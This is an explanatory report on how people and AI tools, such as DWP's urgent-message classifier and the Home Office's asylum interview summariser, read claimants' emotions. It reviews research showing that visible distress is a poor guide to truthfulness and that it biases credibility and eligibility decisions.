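# Risks of AI Reading Claimants' Emotions in Eligibility and Credibility Decisions

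## What does it mean to read a claimant's emotion?

Asylum offices, benefit agencies, courts and complaints services regularly decide cases based on what people tell them. Whoever hears a claim notices how it is told as well as the facts, and may draw conclusions from both. Software now does part of this work. Some programs look for messages from people in danger, while others grade the style of a complaint or summarize a long interview. The worry in every case is that a claim may succeed, fail or be delayed because of how much emotion the person showed.

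Suppose a woman tells an asylum officer that soldiers came to her house one night in March and took her brother, and that she left the country nine days later. She might tell it tearfully, breaking off twice before she can get to the brother. She might tell it flatly, in date order, in the same tone she used to give her address. Or she might tell it angrily, complaining that she has already been through this with four officials and asking why nobody wrote it down. The events she describes are the same each time. Yet an officer who expects grief may believe the tearful version and doubt the flat one, a clerk sorting files may put the tearful version on top of the pile, and a summary of the interview may mention her anger but not the reason for it.

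A claimant is anyone who asks an institution for protection, money, a service or redress, including people usually called applicants or complainants. A claimant's emotional display is the emotion that others can perceive in their face, voice, manner or wording, whatever they feel. A claimant may be just as frightened when speaking flatly as when crying. Demeanour is a broader term for how a person behaves while giving an account, including hesitation, posture and eye contact, but not the content of the account. Flat affect means little or no visible emotion, and flat writing is a written account with little emotional wording.

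The officer has to decide whether to believe her account (credibility) and whether she meets the conditions for a status, payment or service (eligibility). *Untested assumptions* (Herlihy and Turner, 2015) describes how decision-makers in asylum cases consider whether the facts presented meet the refugee criterion and, if they do, whether the applicant can be believed. According to the paper, credibility matters so much because someone who has been detained and tortured is unlikely to have documents to prove it. An officer might believe everything the woman says about the soldiers and still refuse her because they came for a reason unconnected with race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion, the grounds that refugee law recognises.

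Triage sorts cases by urgency or type before anyone decides them. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, distinguishes two kinds in its *Aide-Memoire & Glossary of Case Processing Modalities, Terms and Concepts*. Prioritisation gives preference to people with pressing needs, such as someone who faces arrest or immediate return to danger. The other kind sorts cases by likely outcome, based on early signs that a claim is "manifestly well-founded" or "manifestly unfounded". Urgent cases, strong cases and cases that look unfounded can all go into the same accelerated procedure, so a claimant cannot tell from the speed of her case what the office thinks of it. An office can also "deprioritise" a case, which usually means putting it on hold. UNHCR stresses that this is not a decision on eligibility, but accepts that it may have major consequences for the person.

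### Truth, need and the substance of a claim

An officer who thinks "she is crying, so it must have happened" is treating emotion as a sign of truth. That inference works only if people who tell the truth cry more often than people who do not. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false, and a sign with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. A sympathetic officer may overlook that if crying makes a story more likely to be true, not crying must make it less likely. To be consistent, an officer who gives claimants credit for crying must also count it against them when they do not cry.

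Emotion can also be read as a sign of urgent need, to decide whom staff should speak to today. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software for this on Universal Credit, a benefit whose claimants write to their case managers through an online journal. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record of the tool, it flags messages whose words suggest a risk of harm, and case managers use the flags to choose what to answer first. Staff still review the unflagged messages, and a person always decides the next step. A wrong flag therefore takes a case manager a few minutes to deal with, which makes relying on distress much easier to defend here than in a credibility decision.

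Moving messages flagged for distress to the front of the queue can still do harm. Other claimants wait longer, and someone who reports an emergency in flat prose may be among them. The practice also gives people a reason to produce signs of distress. UNHCR warns that where processing is slow, applicants may misrepresent their situation, or even deliberately put themselves at risk, to meet need-based criteria.

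In a third group of cases, the emotion is part of what the person is claiming. *The Social Security (Personal Independence Payment) Regulations 2013*, which govern a British disability benefit, award points for what a claimant cannot do, and several conditions depend on "overwhelming psychological distress". A claimant scores 10 points if they cannot make any journey because it would cause such distress, and 8 if they cannot engage with other people face to face for the same reason. The distress must relate to an enduring mental health condition or an intellectual or cognitive impairment, so ordinary upset does not count, however visible it is.

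An eligibility decision can depend on a claimant's distress even when the decision-maker has not seen it. In the Upper Tribunal's *AH v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), the claimant AH had anxiety, depression and panic attacks. DWP did not call her in for an assessment. It relied on documents, including her GP's evidence, and on a telephone call with a friend, who described how AH would hyperventilate and shake on a walk and could need two or three hours to calm down at home. On that evidence DWP gave her 10 points. The dispute before the Upper Tribunal was whether she instead met a 12-point condition for people who cannot follow a familiar route without another person. AH's manner in an interview played no part in DWP's finding. The relevant distress occurred on journeys, and a person may be calm when describing it afterwards.

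Compensation schemes can pay for distress as well as financial loss. The rules of Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, let an ombudsman award money for "distress or inconvenience". The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Understanding compensation for distress or inconvenience* gives the example of two customers whose banks sent their statements to the wrong address. Susan's neighbour handed hers over unopened. Roland's father opened his by mistake and told the family about Roland's finances, which started an argument. Roland would probably get more because the same error did him more harm. Awards range from an apology or a payment under £100 to more than £5,000, and the bands depend partly on words such as "considerable" distress (roughly £300 to £750) and "substantial" distress (£750 to £1,500). Anyone applying those words has to judge how bad the distress was, and may be tempted to judge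 it by how upset the complaint letter sounds. The service also considers firmer evidence, such as how long the effects lasted, what they did to the person's health and how much work it took to correct the mistake. It excludes distress that the business did not cause. After a burglary, for example, an insurer pays only for any extra upset it caused by mishandling the claim.

Asylum is the difficult case because lawyers disagree about whether emotion belongs in the claim at all. The treaty definition of a refugee requires "a well-founded fear of being persecuted", which Herlihy and Turner call most unusual for a legal test, with an emotional concept at its heart. On one reading, the applicant has to show both that she is afraid and that her fear has a basis in fact, while another reading drops the first requirement. Under *Well-Founded Fear*, a set of guidelines from a University of Michigan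 colloquium, the test does not involve "any evaluation of an applicant's state of mind". The EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, likewise treats the test as an assessment of future risk that needs an objective method. If the woman in the invented case has to prove that she feels fear, her flat voice can count against both her credibility and her claim to meet the definition. If the test is only about risk, her voice has no bearing on the definition, and the officer should be looking at what soldiers in her country do to families like hers.

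A claimant's tears may be a good reason to ring her back the same day, weak or worthless evidence that her brother was taken, and one piece of evidence among several for a payment for distress. Much unfairness comes from recording an observation for one purpose and using it for another. A note reading "claimant very distressed", typed so that a colleague will call her, stays on the file, and an officer may later count it in favour of her honesty, while the next claimant's file has no such note. The reverse can also happen. In some of the procedures that UNHCR describes, an office can put a case on hold because it raises credibility concerns, so an officer's unease about a flat account could decide how long the claimant waits.

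### Channels and software

An institution can pick up a claimant's emotion from their face, voice, manner and written words, but some of it is lost whenever a claim moves from one channel to another. A telephone assessor can't see the claimant's face. A transcript records only the words, unless the interviewer notes that the claimant wept. The tearful and flat accounts of the soldiers' visit could therefore look almost identical on paper, while the angry account would still look angry because that claimant put her anger into words.

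Emotion recognition software uses a camera or microphone to measure things like the movement of facial muscles or the pitch and pace of speech, and turns the measurements into a label like "sad" or "angry". The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools cover systems that use biometric data, meaning measurements of the body, but not systems that infer emotion from writing, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

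Word-based classifiers work on text, and their mechanism is simple enough to write down. DWP's tool searches each message for particular words and phrases, gives each one a weight, and converts the result into a probability that the message is urgent. The method is logistic regression, which in its standard form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

Each x records whether a phrase occurs in the message, each w is the weight for that phrase, and b is a constant that sets the starting level. If p passes a threshold the department has chosen, the message appears in red on the case manager's dashboard. A program of this kind can detect distress only through the phrases on its list. DWP also strips punctuation and emojis when it prepares the data, so a row of exclamation marks or a crying face adds nothing to the score.

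A language model is software trained on large amounts of text that can classify, summarise, score or write text. Because it takes account of context, it can usually tell "I'm dying to hear from you" from "I think I'm dying", which a search for single words cannot. Users give it instructions in ordinary sentences. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a paper on AI decisions about bank complaints, includes a set of instructions for a model to grade the writing as low, medium or high on properties such as logical coherence, the ordering of events and the use of reasons. The model also grades how forcefully the writer asks, rating "modest or tentative" requests low and "insistent demands" high. The instructions tell the model not to judge whether the complaint is justified, but a person or a second program could still use the grades to do so.

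Summarising an interview is a less obvious way of reading emotion. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses AI to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews, and its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents the tool as an aid to decision-makers. The tool runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and went into full use in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*. The group, which campaigns on digital rights, objects that the tool writes new text and can therefore omit important facts. In the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris replied to similar concerns that staff cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence themselves. Such a tool gives no score for emotion, but it has to choose what to include, and it may leave out a detail such as "she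 became upset when asked about her brother". If it keeps that sentence, the officer may read it before any of her own words.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a tool flags cases. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, and 10 of them come from people at risk of harm. The tool flags 50 messages, and 8 of those come from people at risk. Precision is the share of flagged cases that needed a flag, here 8 out of 50, or 16%. Recall is the share of cases needing a flag that got one, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Both figures are close to what DWP has recorded for its journal tool.

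The 16% precision is low in large part because the risk is rare. The tool raised a false alarm on 42 of the 990 messages from writers who were not at risk, about 4%. If it ran with the same error rates on a batch in which 100 of the 1,000 writers were at risk, it would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag about 38 others, for a precision of 68%. Precision measured in one office is therefore a poor guide to precision in another where what the tool detects is more or less common. Precision also depends on the threshold. Lowering it catches more of the people at risk but usually adds false alarms, so recall rises and precision tends to fall.

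Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens to the 42 people who are wrongly flagged. If a flag leads a case manager to read their message sooner, they lose nothing and everyone else waits slightly longer. If the flag instead marks accounts whose tone seems untruthful, and officers refuse those claims, the office would turn away 42 honest claimants to catch 8 dishonest ones.

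## Does visible emotion show whether someone is telling the truth?

Visible emotion is a poor guide to whether someone is telling the truth. It may carry a little information, but studies disagree about whether showing more emotion is a sign of truth or of lying, and in some of them the liars showed more. An officer who treats tears as strong evidence will make many mistakes, and a good share of them will be disbelieving truthful people who stay calm.

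### How far a sign should move belief

Statisticians call an officer's belief before she sees the claimant's manner the prior. Suppose she has read the file and thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Her prior is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (share of true accounts with the sign ÷ share of false accounts with the sign).

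Suppose, for illustration, that distress appears in 50% of true accounts and 40% of false ones, and that a decision-maker starts out 50% sure a claimant is telling the truth. If the claimant is distressed, the odds that the account is true become 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25 to 1, and the decision-maker's belief should rise to about 56%. If the claimant is calm, the odds become 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83 to 1, and that belief should fall to about 45%. Either way, the decision-maker should be nearly as unsure as at the start.

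Now suppose the officer assumes that distress appears in 80% of true accounts and 20% of false ones. Her ratio is 4 for distress and 0.25 for calm, so her estimate that a claimant is truthful rises to 80% if the claimant is distressed and falls to 20% if the claimant is calm. Only her assumption about how truthful people behave has changed, and that is enough to turn an undecided claim into a refusal. The emotional victim effect, the greater readiness to believe complainants who look distressed, rests on an assumption of this kind.

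Suppose half of 1,000 claimants are telling the truth, and 50% of the truthful claimants and 40% of the liars show distress. An officer who believes every distressed claimant and disbelieves every calm one will judge 550 claims correctly. She will also disbelieve 250 of the 500 truthful claimants and believe 200 of the 500 liars.

It also matters how often claims of a given type are true. If four out of five are true, a claimant's calm manner should lower the decision-maker's confidence that the claim is true from 80% to about 77%. Under her own assumption, it falls to 50%.

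### How well people spot lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, about 41 people judged 16 messages, half of them lies, each from a different stranger and lasting under a minute. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

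In those results, judges accepted 61% of the truths and about 52% of the lies, so a verdict of "truthful" has a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.17. An officer who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and learns only that an ordinary observer found the speaker truthful, should raise that estimate to 54%.

Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some ability to detect lies. People rated truths as more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than 60% of those in a large compilation of social psychology research. That comparison is fair, but the error rate matters more to a claimant, and 46% of the judgments were wrong.

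Seeing the speaker helped judges very little. Those who had only silent video were right 50.5% of the time, practically chance, while those with sound alone were right 53% of the time and those with both 54%. In experiments that compared the two directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched a silent video. On silent video, judges also rated 54% of unmotivated speakers truthful but only 47% of those with a reason to want to be believed. Motivation made no such difference to how honest people sounded. Bond and DePaulo suggest that observers imagine a liar as tormented and anxious, and that an honest speaker who is afraid of being disbelieved comes to resemble that image. Their explanation would apply to claimants whose safety or rent depends on an interview. However, the comparison between motivated and unmotivated speakers is across different studies, so something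 other than motivation may explain part of the gap.

There is little sign that officials with real cases do better, even though most of the judges in these studies were students and many of the lies had no consequences for the liar. Ten Brinke and Porter (2012), in *Cry Me a River*, a study of murderers, cite research in which most observers, including police, did no better than chance. Herlihy and Turner note that professionals are more confident in their judgements. In experiments that tested familiarity, judges who had seen the speaker before were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for other judges.

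The experiments also used equal numbers of lies and truths, but real caseloads are rarely split evenly. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) takes up this problem in a re-analysis of the same data. If 900 of 1,000 claimants were truthful and an office's staff judged like the people in the experiments, they would doubt about 350 truthful claimants and fewer than 50 liars, so about seven of every eight people they doubted would be honest.

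### Which signs go with lying

People everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact, according to Levine (2018), and many also expect them to fidget and seem nervous. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) checked such beliefs by combining 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying. Many of the signs had no discernible link with lying, or only a weak one. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and told less compelling stories. They also seemed more tense, by about 0.27 standard deviations, so someone judging by tension alone would be right about 55% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who treats visible distress as a sign of honesty, because agitation counts slightly against a speaker, if it counts at all.

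People may do badly with such signs because they look for the wrong ones or because there is little to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested both explanations with four meta-analyses, one of which related 66 behaviours to people's verdicts across 153 samples. Observers were most inclined to suspect speakers who struck them as incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), but the main limit on accuracy was the weakness of the signs themselves. Observers' intuitions about lying were more accurate than their stated beliefs about it. Hartwig and Bond concluded that an interviewer gains more by getting liars and truth-tellers to behave differently than by learning a better list of signs. Training officers to read people is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

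Published research may overstate even the weak signs of lying. Journals prefer to publish positive results, and a small study can get one only if it happens to find a large effect. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, simulated how this would affect the literature and found that many published effects may be greatly inflated. According to *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (2022), the simulation showed that a slight bias towards positive findings would be enough to produce the existing data even if no verbal or nonverbal sign of lying were useful. The 2022 paper also notes that the more often researchers have studied a sign, the weaker the evidence for it.

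What people say is a better guide to whether they are lying than how they behave. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more, and a method that combines several signs can in theory reach about 68% accuracy. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that classify written or transcribed statements as true or false, and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Language models did no better than older statistical methods. If a program with that accuracy made errors equally often on true and false statements, it would wrongly classify 128 of every 500 truthful people as liars.

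There are also reasons to expect accuracy below 74% on real claims. Two in five reports dealt with fake reviews, and four in five used English. Only 12% used statements that researchers could fully verify, while about a quarter relied on proxies for the truth, such as a court's verdict or a human rater's impression. Accuracy was about five points lower when researchers tested a program on a different dataset from the one that trained it. Loconte and colleagues put accuracy at 62% in controlled offline experiments, which are closer to an interview than online surveys are. These programs also use far more of a statement than its emotional words, so their scores don't measure how much emotional wording adds.

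### From a face to a feeling

When a woman cries as she describes soldiers taking her brother, an officer who believes her because of the tears is inferring that they show grief and that the grief means soldiers really took him. Lie-detection studies test both inferences together, while other research examines only the first, the link between facial expression and feeling.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, reviews research on how reliably anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise go with their textbook facial expressions, and whether those expressions also occur for other reasons. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but how they show a feeling varies a great deal between cultures, between situations, and between people in the same situation. A scowl can also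 mean that someone is concentrating. The review concludes that nobody can confidently infer what a person feels from facial movements alone.

In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), a reply in the same journal, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that the debate had fixed on six emotions and six stock faces, and that people express and recognise dozens of emotions through face, voice and body together. If they are right, an officer who watches and listens to a claimant may recognise her emotions better than studies of photographs suggest, but the officer still could not tell what caused them. A claimant's grief for her brother may be real even if he died in a road accident and not in the way she says.

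Because faces are an unreliable guide to feelings, judgments based on them are weaker too, as another invented example shows. Suppose that 90% of truthful claimants feel grief as they speak and only 30% of liars do. If an officer could see the feeling itself, grief would raise her belief that a claimant is truthful from 50% to 75%, and its absence would lower it to about 13%. But suppose she sees only the face, and that 40% of those who feel grief show it, while 10% of those who do not feel it look as if they do. Visible grief then appears in 37% of true accounts and 19% of false ones. Seeing it raises her belief to 66%, and not seeing it lowers her belief only to 44%. Not seeing grief is close to worthless as evidence of lying because most grieving people in the example do not show it.

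### Why a truthful person may look calm or odd

After trauma, what people show can differ from what they feel. Michael Griffin, Patricia Resick and Mindy Mechanic (1997) recorded the heart rate and skin conductance of 85 women as they talked about being raped within the previous two weeks. Women who had dissociated strongly during the attack, feeling detached from themselves or from what was happening, had weaker physical reactions that did not match the distress they reported. The study did not measure facial expression, but someone whose body does not react is unlikely to tremble or cry as an officer expects.

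The effect of emotional numbing, a common symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), on visible emotion is less clear. In *Emotional processing in posttraumatic stress disorder* (2000), Brett Litz and colleagues showed pictures to combat veterans after reminding them of the war. Veterans with PTSD reacted less with their faces to pleasant pictures than veterans without it, but this does not establish that numb people also show less grief. Trauma can also make people look agitated. Herlihy, Evans Cameron and Turner point out in *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination* (2023) that signs of anxiety, PTSD and depression overlap with what people take to be signs of lying, so a traumatised claimant can lose credibility by being too calm or too nervous.

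People with schizophrenia can feel strong emotion while their faces show little of it. Ann Kring and John Neale (1996) showed emotional film clips to people with and without the illness. The patients' faces moved less, but they reported as much emotion as the others and their skin conductance reacted more. Parkinson's disease stiffens the muscles of the face, and even specialists can misread the result. In *Practitioners' impressions of patients with Parkinson's disease* (2004), Linda Tickle-Degnen and Kathleen Lyons had health practitioners watch patients on video. The practitioners judged the personalities of the patients whose faces moved least more negatively and less accurately.

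Medication may also blunt emotion. In a 2017 survey by Guy Goodwin and colleagues, 46% of 669 people taking antidepressants for depression reported emotional blunting. The survey could not show whether the drugs or the depression caused it, since depression can blunt emotion by itself. A benefits assessor does not need to know which one made a claimant seem indifferent, because neither has anything to do with honesty.

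Autistic people's manner often strikes observers as unusual, even when they show plenty of emotion. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (2022), Alliyza Lim, Robyn Young and Neil Brewer showed members of the public video interviews with autistic and non-autistic adults. The viewers rated the autistic adults as more deceptive and less credible. Many autistic people avoid eye contact, which is the behaviour people most widely associate with lying.

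In an earlier study, Noah Sasson and colleagues (2017) found that observers formed less favourable first impressions of autistic people than of non-autistic people from video and sound. The difference disappeared when observers read only what the person had said, which suggests that it came from manner. The observers rated likeability and similar traits, not truthfulness, but the results suggest that a transcript could protect some claimants if nobody adds notes on their manner.

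Claimants may also seem calm because they have told their story many times. In a common treatment for PTSD, patients repeatedly describe the traumatic event aloud until it upsets them less. Lisa Jaycox, Edna Foa and Andrew Morral (1998) followed 37 women who did this after an assault. Some started out very distressed and grew steadily calmer over the sessions, while others did not. Repeating a story to officials is not therapy and may not have the same effect. But a claimant who has already told hers to a border guard, a lawyer, a doctor and a caseworker may show little emotion the fifth time, and the officer hearing it has no way of knowing how she told it the first time.

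Culture affects which emotions people think they may show, and to whom. David Matsumoto, Seung Hee Yoo and Johnny Fontaine, in *Mapping Expressive Differences Around the World* (2008), asked more than 5,000 people in 32 countries how one should behave when feeling various emotions. Norms in more individualist countries allowed more expression overall. People generally thought it more acceptable to show emotion to members of their own group than to outsiders, and an immigration officer is very much an outsider to a claimant. The survey recorded what people consider proper, and they may behave differently under stress.

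Many of these causes are probably more common among claimants than among the students in lie-detection experiments, and some are the reason for the claim. They can also remove any value the sign had. In the first example, distress appeared in 50% of true accounts and 40% of false ones. If numbing, illness or habit lowered the first figure to 40%, the ratio would be 1, and the officer would learn nothing from whether a claimant showed distress.

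### The best case for emotion

People who think visible emotion can reveal lies can fairly object that laboratory lies are trivial. A student who lies about a film has nothing to hide and no strong feeling to fake. DePaulo and colleagues found clearer signs of lying when speakers were motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake and not just money. Charles Darwin proposed that people cannot voluntarily control some facial muscles, so a liar's strong feelings might show.

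Ten Brinke and Porter studied television footage of 78 people pleading for help over a missing or murdered relative. Courts later convicted 35 of them of involvement in the relative's death, on evidence such as DNA, phone taps and security footage. Coders who did not know which pleaders were lying classified the upper and lower face separately in each of 74,731 video frames. The killers often failed to produce convincing sadness and showed traces of happiness. They also used fewer words and more tentative language. Combining these two verbal signs with a raised eyebrow and a smile identified the liars with 90% accuracy.

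This is far better evidence than an officer's hunch, but it offers her little practical help because she cannot examine an interview frame by frame. The two groups of pleaders also differed in ways other than honesty. Of the 35 killers, 20 were pleading for a spouse or partner, compared with one of the 43 innocent people, most of whom were appealing for a child or another close blood relative. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect their relationship to the person they were pleading for, rather than whether they were lying.

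In *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (2025), ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues tested whether the signs work on new cases by repeating the study with other pleaders, under a plan that the journal reviewed in advance. Some signs appeared again and others did not. Together, the signs did no better than chance at detecting deception, ten Brinke explained in UBC Okanagan's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* (2025). She advised against assuming that signals that work in one group apply to everyone.

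The fall from 90% to chance is a reason for caution about similar figures for software. *Deception detection with machine learning* reviewed 81 papers, 32 of which used facial expressions or other signs of emotion. The highest accuracy reported among those 32 was 97%. Such a figure means little until the program has succeeded on people, questions and recordings not used to build it.

Markey and colleagues (2022) offer the strongest remaining evidence that emotion is informative, because they tested their signs of deception on new cases. They studied emergency calls in which adults reported a homicide. Judges sorted 86 features of 82 calls, and the resulting profile of a deceptive caller also distinguished liars from honest callers in 64 other calls. But the deceptive callers displayed more emotion. They sounded worried, moody, nervous and self-dramatising, and told their stories with less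 structure and focus.

That result is worse than finding no signal for an officer who treats tears as a sign of honesty, because her rule would have favoured the guilty callers. The killers on television imitated sadness poorly, while the killers on the telephone showed excessive emotion. Unless she knows which pattern false claims follow, she cannot tell whether a claimant's distress should make her more or less likely to believe the claim.

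## How much does a witness's emotion sway jurors, police and judges?

People who judge testimony give weight to emotion even though it is poor evidence of honesty. Most of the research concerns women who report rape. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) combined 20 experiments in which 3,128 people judged a complainant's credibility. The participants included police officers, judges, members of the public and mock jurors (people playing the part of jurors). Some watched or read about a woman who was visibly distressed as she told her story, and others a woman who kept her emotions under control.

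Participants found the distressed woman more credible. Nitschke and colleagues call the difference small to moderate, which conventionally means about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. If half the people who see the controlled version believe the woman, a shift of that size would raise the share to between 58% and 69% for the distressed version, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve and that people believe anyone they rate above a fixed level. If the other evidence led 90% to believe the controlled version, distress would add only three to six points. Emotion should therefore matter most in close cases, and rape cases are often close. The University of Queensland's *Emotional rape victims seen as more believable* (2019), a press statement on the research, reports that complainant and defendant know each other in up to 88% of cases. Much then depends on whether people believe her when she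 says she did not consent.

The preference for positive results that may have inflated research on lying could have inflated this effect too. Nitschke and colleagues checked for this with a p-curve analysis, which examines the spread of statistically significant p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and journals usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Very low values such as 0.01 tend to outnumber those just under 0.05 when an effect is real, but values tend to bunch just under 0.05 when researchers have tried one analysis after another until one gave a significant result. The analysis suggested that selective reporting is unlikely to explain the emotional victim effect. The true effect could still be smaller than the average across studies, because a p-curve leaves out studies without significant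 results.

Nitschke and colleagues found no reliable difference between criminal justice professionals and prospective jurors in how much a complainant's emotion swayed them. The comparison divided only 20 studies between the two groups, so it could have missed a modest difference, but it offers no evidence that training or experience protects decision-makers. The University of Queensland lists judges, police officers and trainees among those influenced. The effect was also much the same whether participants watched the complainant or read about her, which suggests that reading that a woman wept may be enough to sway someone who decides from a file.

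### Expectation and compassion

There are two main explanations for why a victim's emotion affects whether people believe her. Under expectancy violation, observers become suspicious when a woman doesn't behave as they think a real victim would. Under the compassion account, a crying woman arouses sympathy, and people are readier to believe someone they feel for. In 2010 the Swedish psychologists Karl Ask and Sara Landström tested both together by comparing reactions to an emotional and a numbed victim. The emotional victim matched observers' expectations better and aroused more compassion, and each of these helped to explain why they believed her more. Information about trauma might correct a mistaken expectation but is less likely to change whom an observer feels sorry for.

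*Expectancy Violation and Perceptions of Rape Victim Credibility* (Hackett, Day and Mohr, 2008) provides the clearest evidence that the effect of a witness's emotion depends on what observers expect. The researchers showed 137 psychology students a video of a woman reporting a rape, in which her crying, eye contact and tone of voice were either expressive or restrained, and asked what the students expected of rape victims in general. Her expressiveness made no significant difference to her credibility across the whole group, but students who strongly expected a victim to show emotion found the expressive woman significantly more credible.

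A modest average can therefore hide a strong bias in some people. If four observers in ten hold that expectation and rate a tearful woman 0.8 standard deviations higher, while her tears do not affect the other six, the average gain is 0.32 standard deviations, well within the range that Nitschke and colleagues describe. A jury of twelve would probably include both kinds of people, who could argue with each other. When a single officer decides the case, the effect of a claimant's tears depends on which kind of person that officer is.

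An observer's feelings can also work against a woman who cries. In *Credibility judgments in context* (2018), 172 trainees at a Swedish police academy judged a woman who said her boyfriend had assaulted her. She was an actress, but the trainees believed she was a real complainant. She either cried and hesitated or spoke in a steady voice, and she appeared either in person or on video. For some trainees, her account also contradicted her earlier police interview on the time, place and kind of violence. Trainees believed her more when she appeared in person and when her accounts matched. Crying made her more believable because it fitted what the trainees expected, but their compassion and their inclination to approach or avoid her had the opposite effect and appear to have cancelled the gain, most likely because the crying repelled some of them.

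People tend to copy the facial expressions they see, which may help them understand what others feel. *Complainant emotional expressions and perceived credibility* (2018) tested whether this mimicry affects how credible people find a rape complainant. Of its 362 participants, some were told to mimic the complainant's face as they watched her, some were told not to, and the rest got no such instruction. Participants found the emotional complainant no more believable than the unemotional one. Those told not to mimic her believed her less, apparently because they understood her feelings less well. Officials who keep a blank face during interviews might become more sceptical in the same way, although nobody has shown that.

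These failures to find the usual effect are weaker evidence against it than they seem. The experiments in the meta-analysis had about 156 participants on average. If the true difference is 0.35 standard deviations, an experiment of that size would miss it about four times in ten. The mimicry experiment is stronger evidence, because a simple comparison with 362 people would miss such a difference only about once in ten. But two of its three groups were following an odd instruction about their own faces, which may have changed how they watched.

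Feelings about a person can also change how people read the rest of the evidence. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (2025) describes mock jurors' reactions to three civil cases. Jurors who felt more negative towards the defendant agreed more with the other side's evidence, even when it had nothing to do with the defendant, and were more likely to find the defendant liable and award higher damages. They still thought they were deciding on the facts. This is a correlation, so some jurors may have disliked the defendant because they found the evidence convincing. But if feelings do affect how people read evidence, an officer who is asked to set aside a claimant's manner cannot do so just by leaving it out of her written reasons, because it may already have affected how she read the documents.

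### Men, other crimes and the wrong kind of emotion

The effect is much less certain for anyone other than a woman reporting a sexual offence. Landström and colleagues (2015) varied the emotion of a man who said he had been assaulted, and it made no difference to his credibility, although observers believed him more in person than on video. Alice Bosma and colleagues (2018) also did not reproduce the effect with victims of other types of crime. Men who report sexual offences face a separate disadvantage. *Mock Jurors' Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims*, a 2025 review, found no difference in verdicts between male and female victims in ten studies, about half of those it covered, but in five studies jurors saw male victims in a worse light despite reaching similar verdicts. Few experiments have tested how a tearful man would fare in a claim for protection or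 benefits, so we can't assume that crying would help him as it helps a woman.

Even for women, only some emotions help. *Handle with care* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022), which draws on the 2019 meta-analysis and a second review of the same field, reports that observers gave less credence to complainants who seemed angry or "too emotional". Jonathan Golding and colleagues (2003) found that people believed a teary child witness more than a calm one or one who cried hysterically. The angry woman in the invented asylum case may therefore be believed no more than the emotionally flat one.

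Observers also compare a person's emotion with the seriousness of the event and with their earlier behaviour. Mary Rose, Janice Nadler and Jim Clark (2006) found that people judge victims by whether their reaction seems proportionate to the crime. Marc Klippenstine and Regina Schuller (2012) varied a sexual assault complainant's demeanour both soon after the assault and at trial, and found that matching demeanour helped her. This puts claimants whom officials interview several times at risk. A woman who weeps at the border and speaks calmly a year later may look inconsistent, when she may only have got used to telling the story.

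A victim's suffering can also make people think worse of her. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that some observers protect their belief that the world is fair by deciding that an innocent victim somehow deserved what happened. In *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (2020), Rael Dawtry and colleagues combined 55 results from this research and found that observers disparaged victims more when the situation affected the observers more emotionally, for instance because it was vivid and seemed real. Two new experiments pointed the same way. These studies measured contempt for the victim's character, not disbelief, and they concerned the observer's emotion, not the victim's. They still count against the idea that the more moving an account is, the more it helps the person giving it.

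### The defendant's face

Observers also have expectations of defendants, and these are harder to meet. In 1998 Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells published interviews with jurors from death penalty cases in South Carolina. Jurors who believed the defendant was sorry tended to vote for life imprisonment, although remorse made little difference when they thought the killing extremely vicious. Scott Sundby's *The Capital Jury and Absolution*, published the same year, drew on interviews with Californian jurors, many of whom took a blank or bored expression during the trial as proof that the defendant felt nothing. Remorse could also backfire, because a defendant who had denied the killing and then expressed sorrow after his conviction looked insincere.

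Courts can legitimately consider remorse in sentencing, where it is part of what they are deciding, much as distress can be part of a claim for compensation. But if jurors convict an innocent defendant, his honest refusal to show remorse will count against him.

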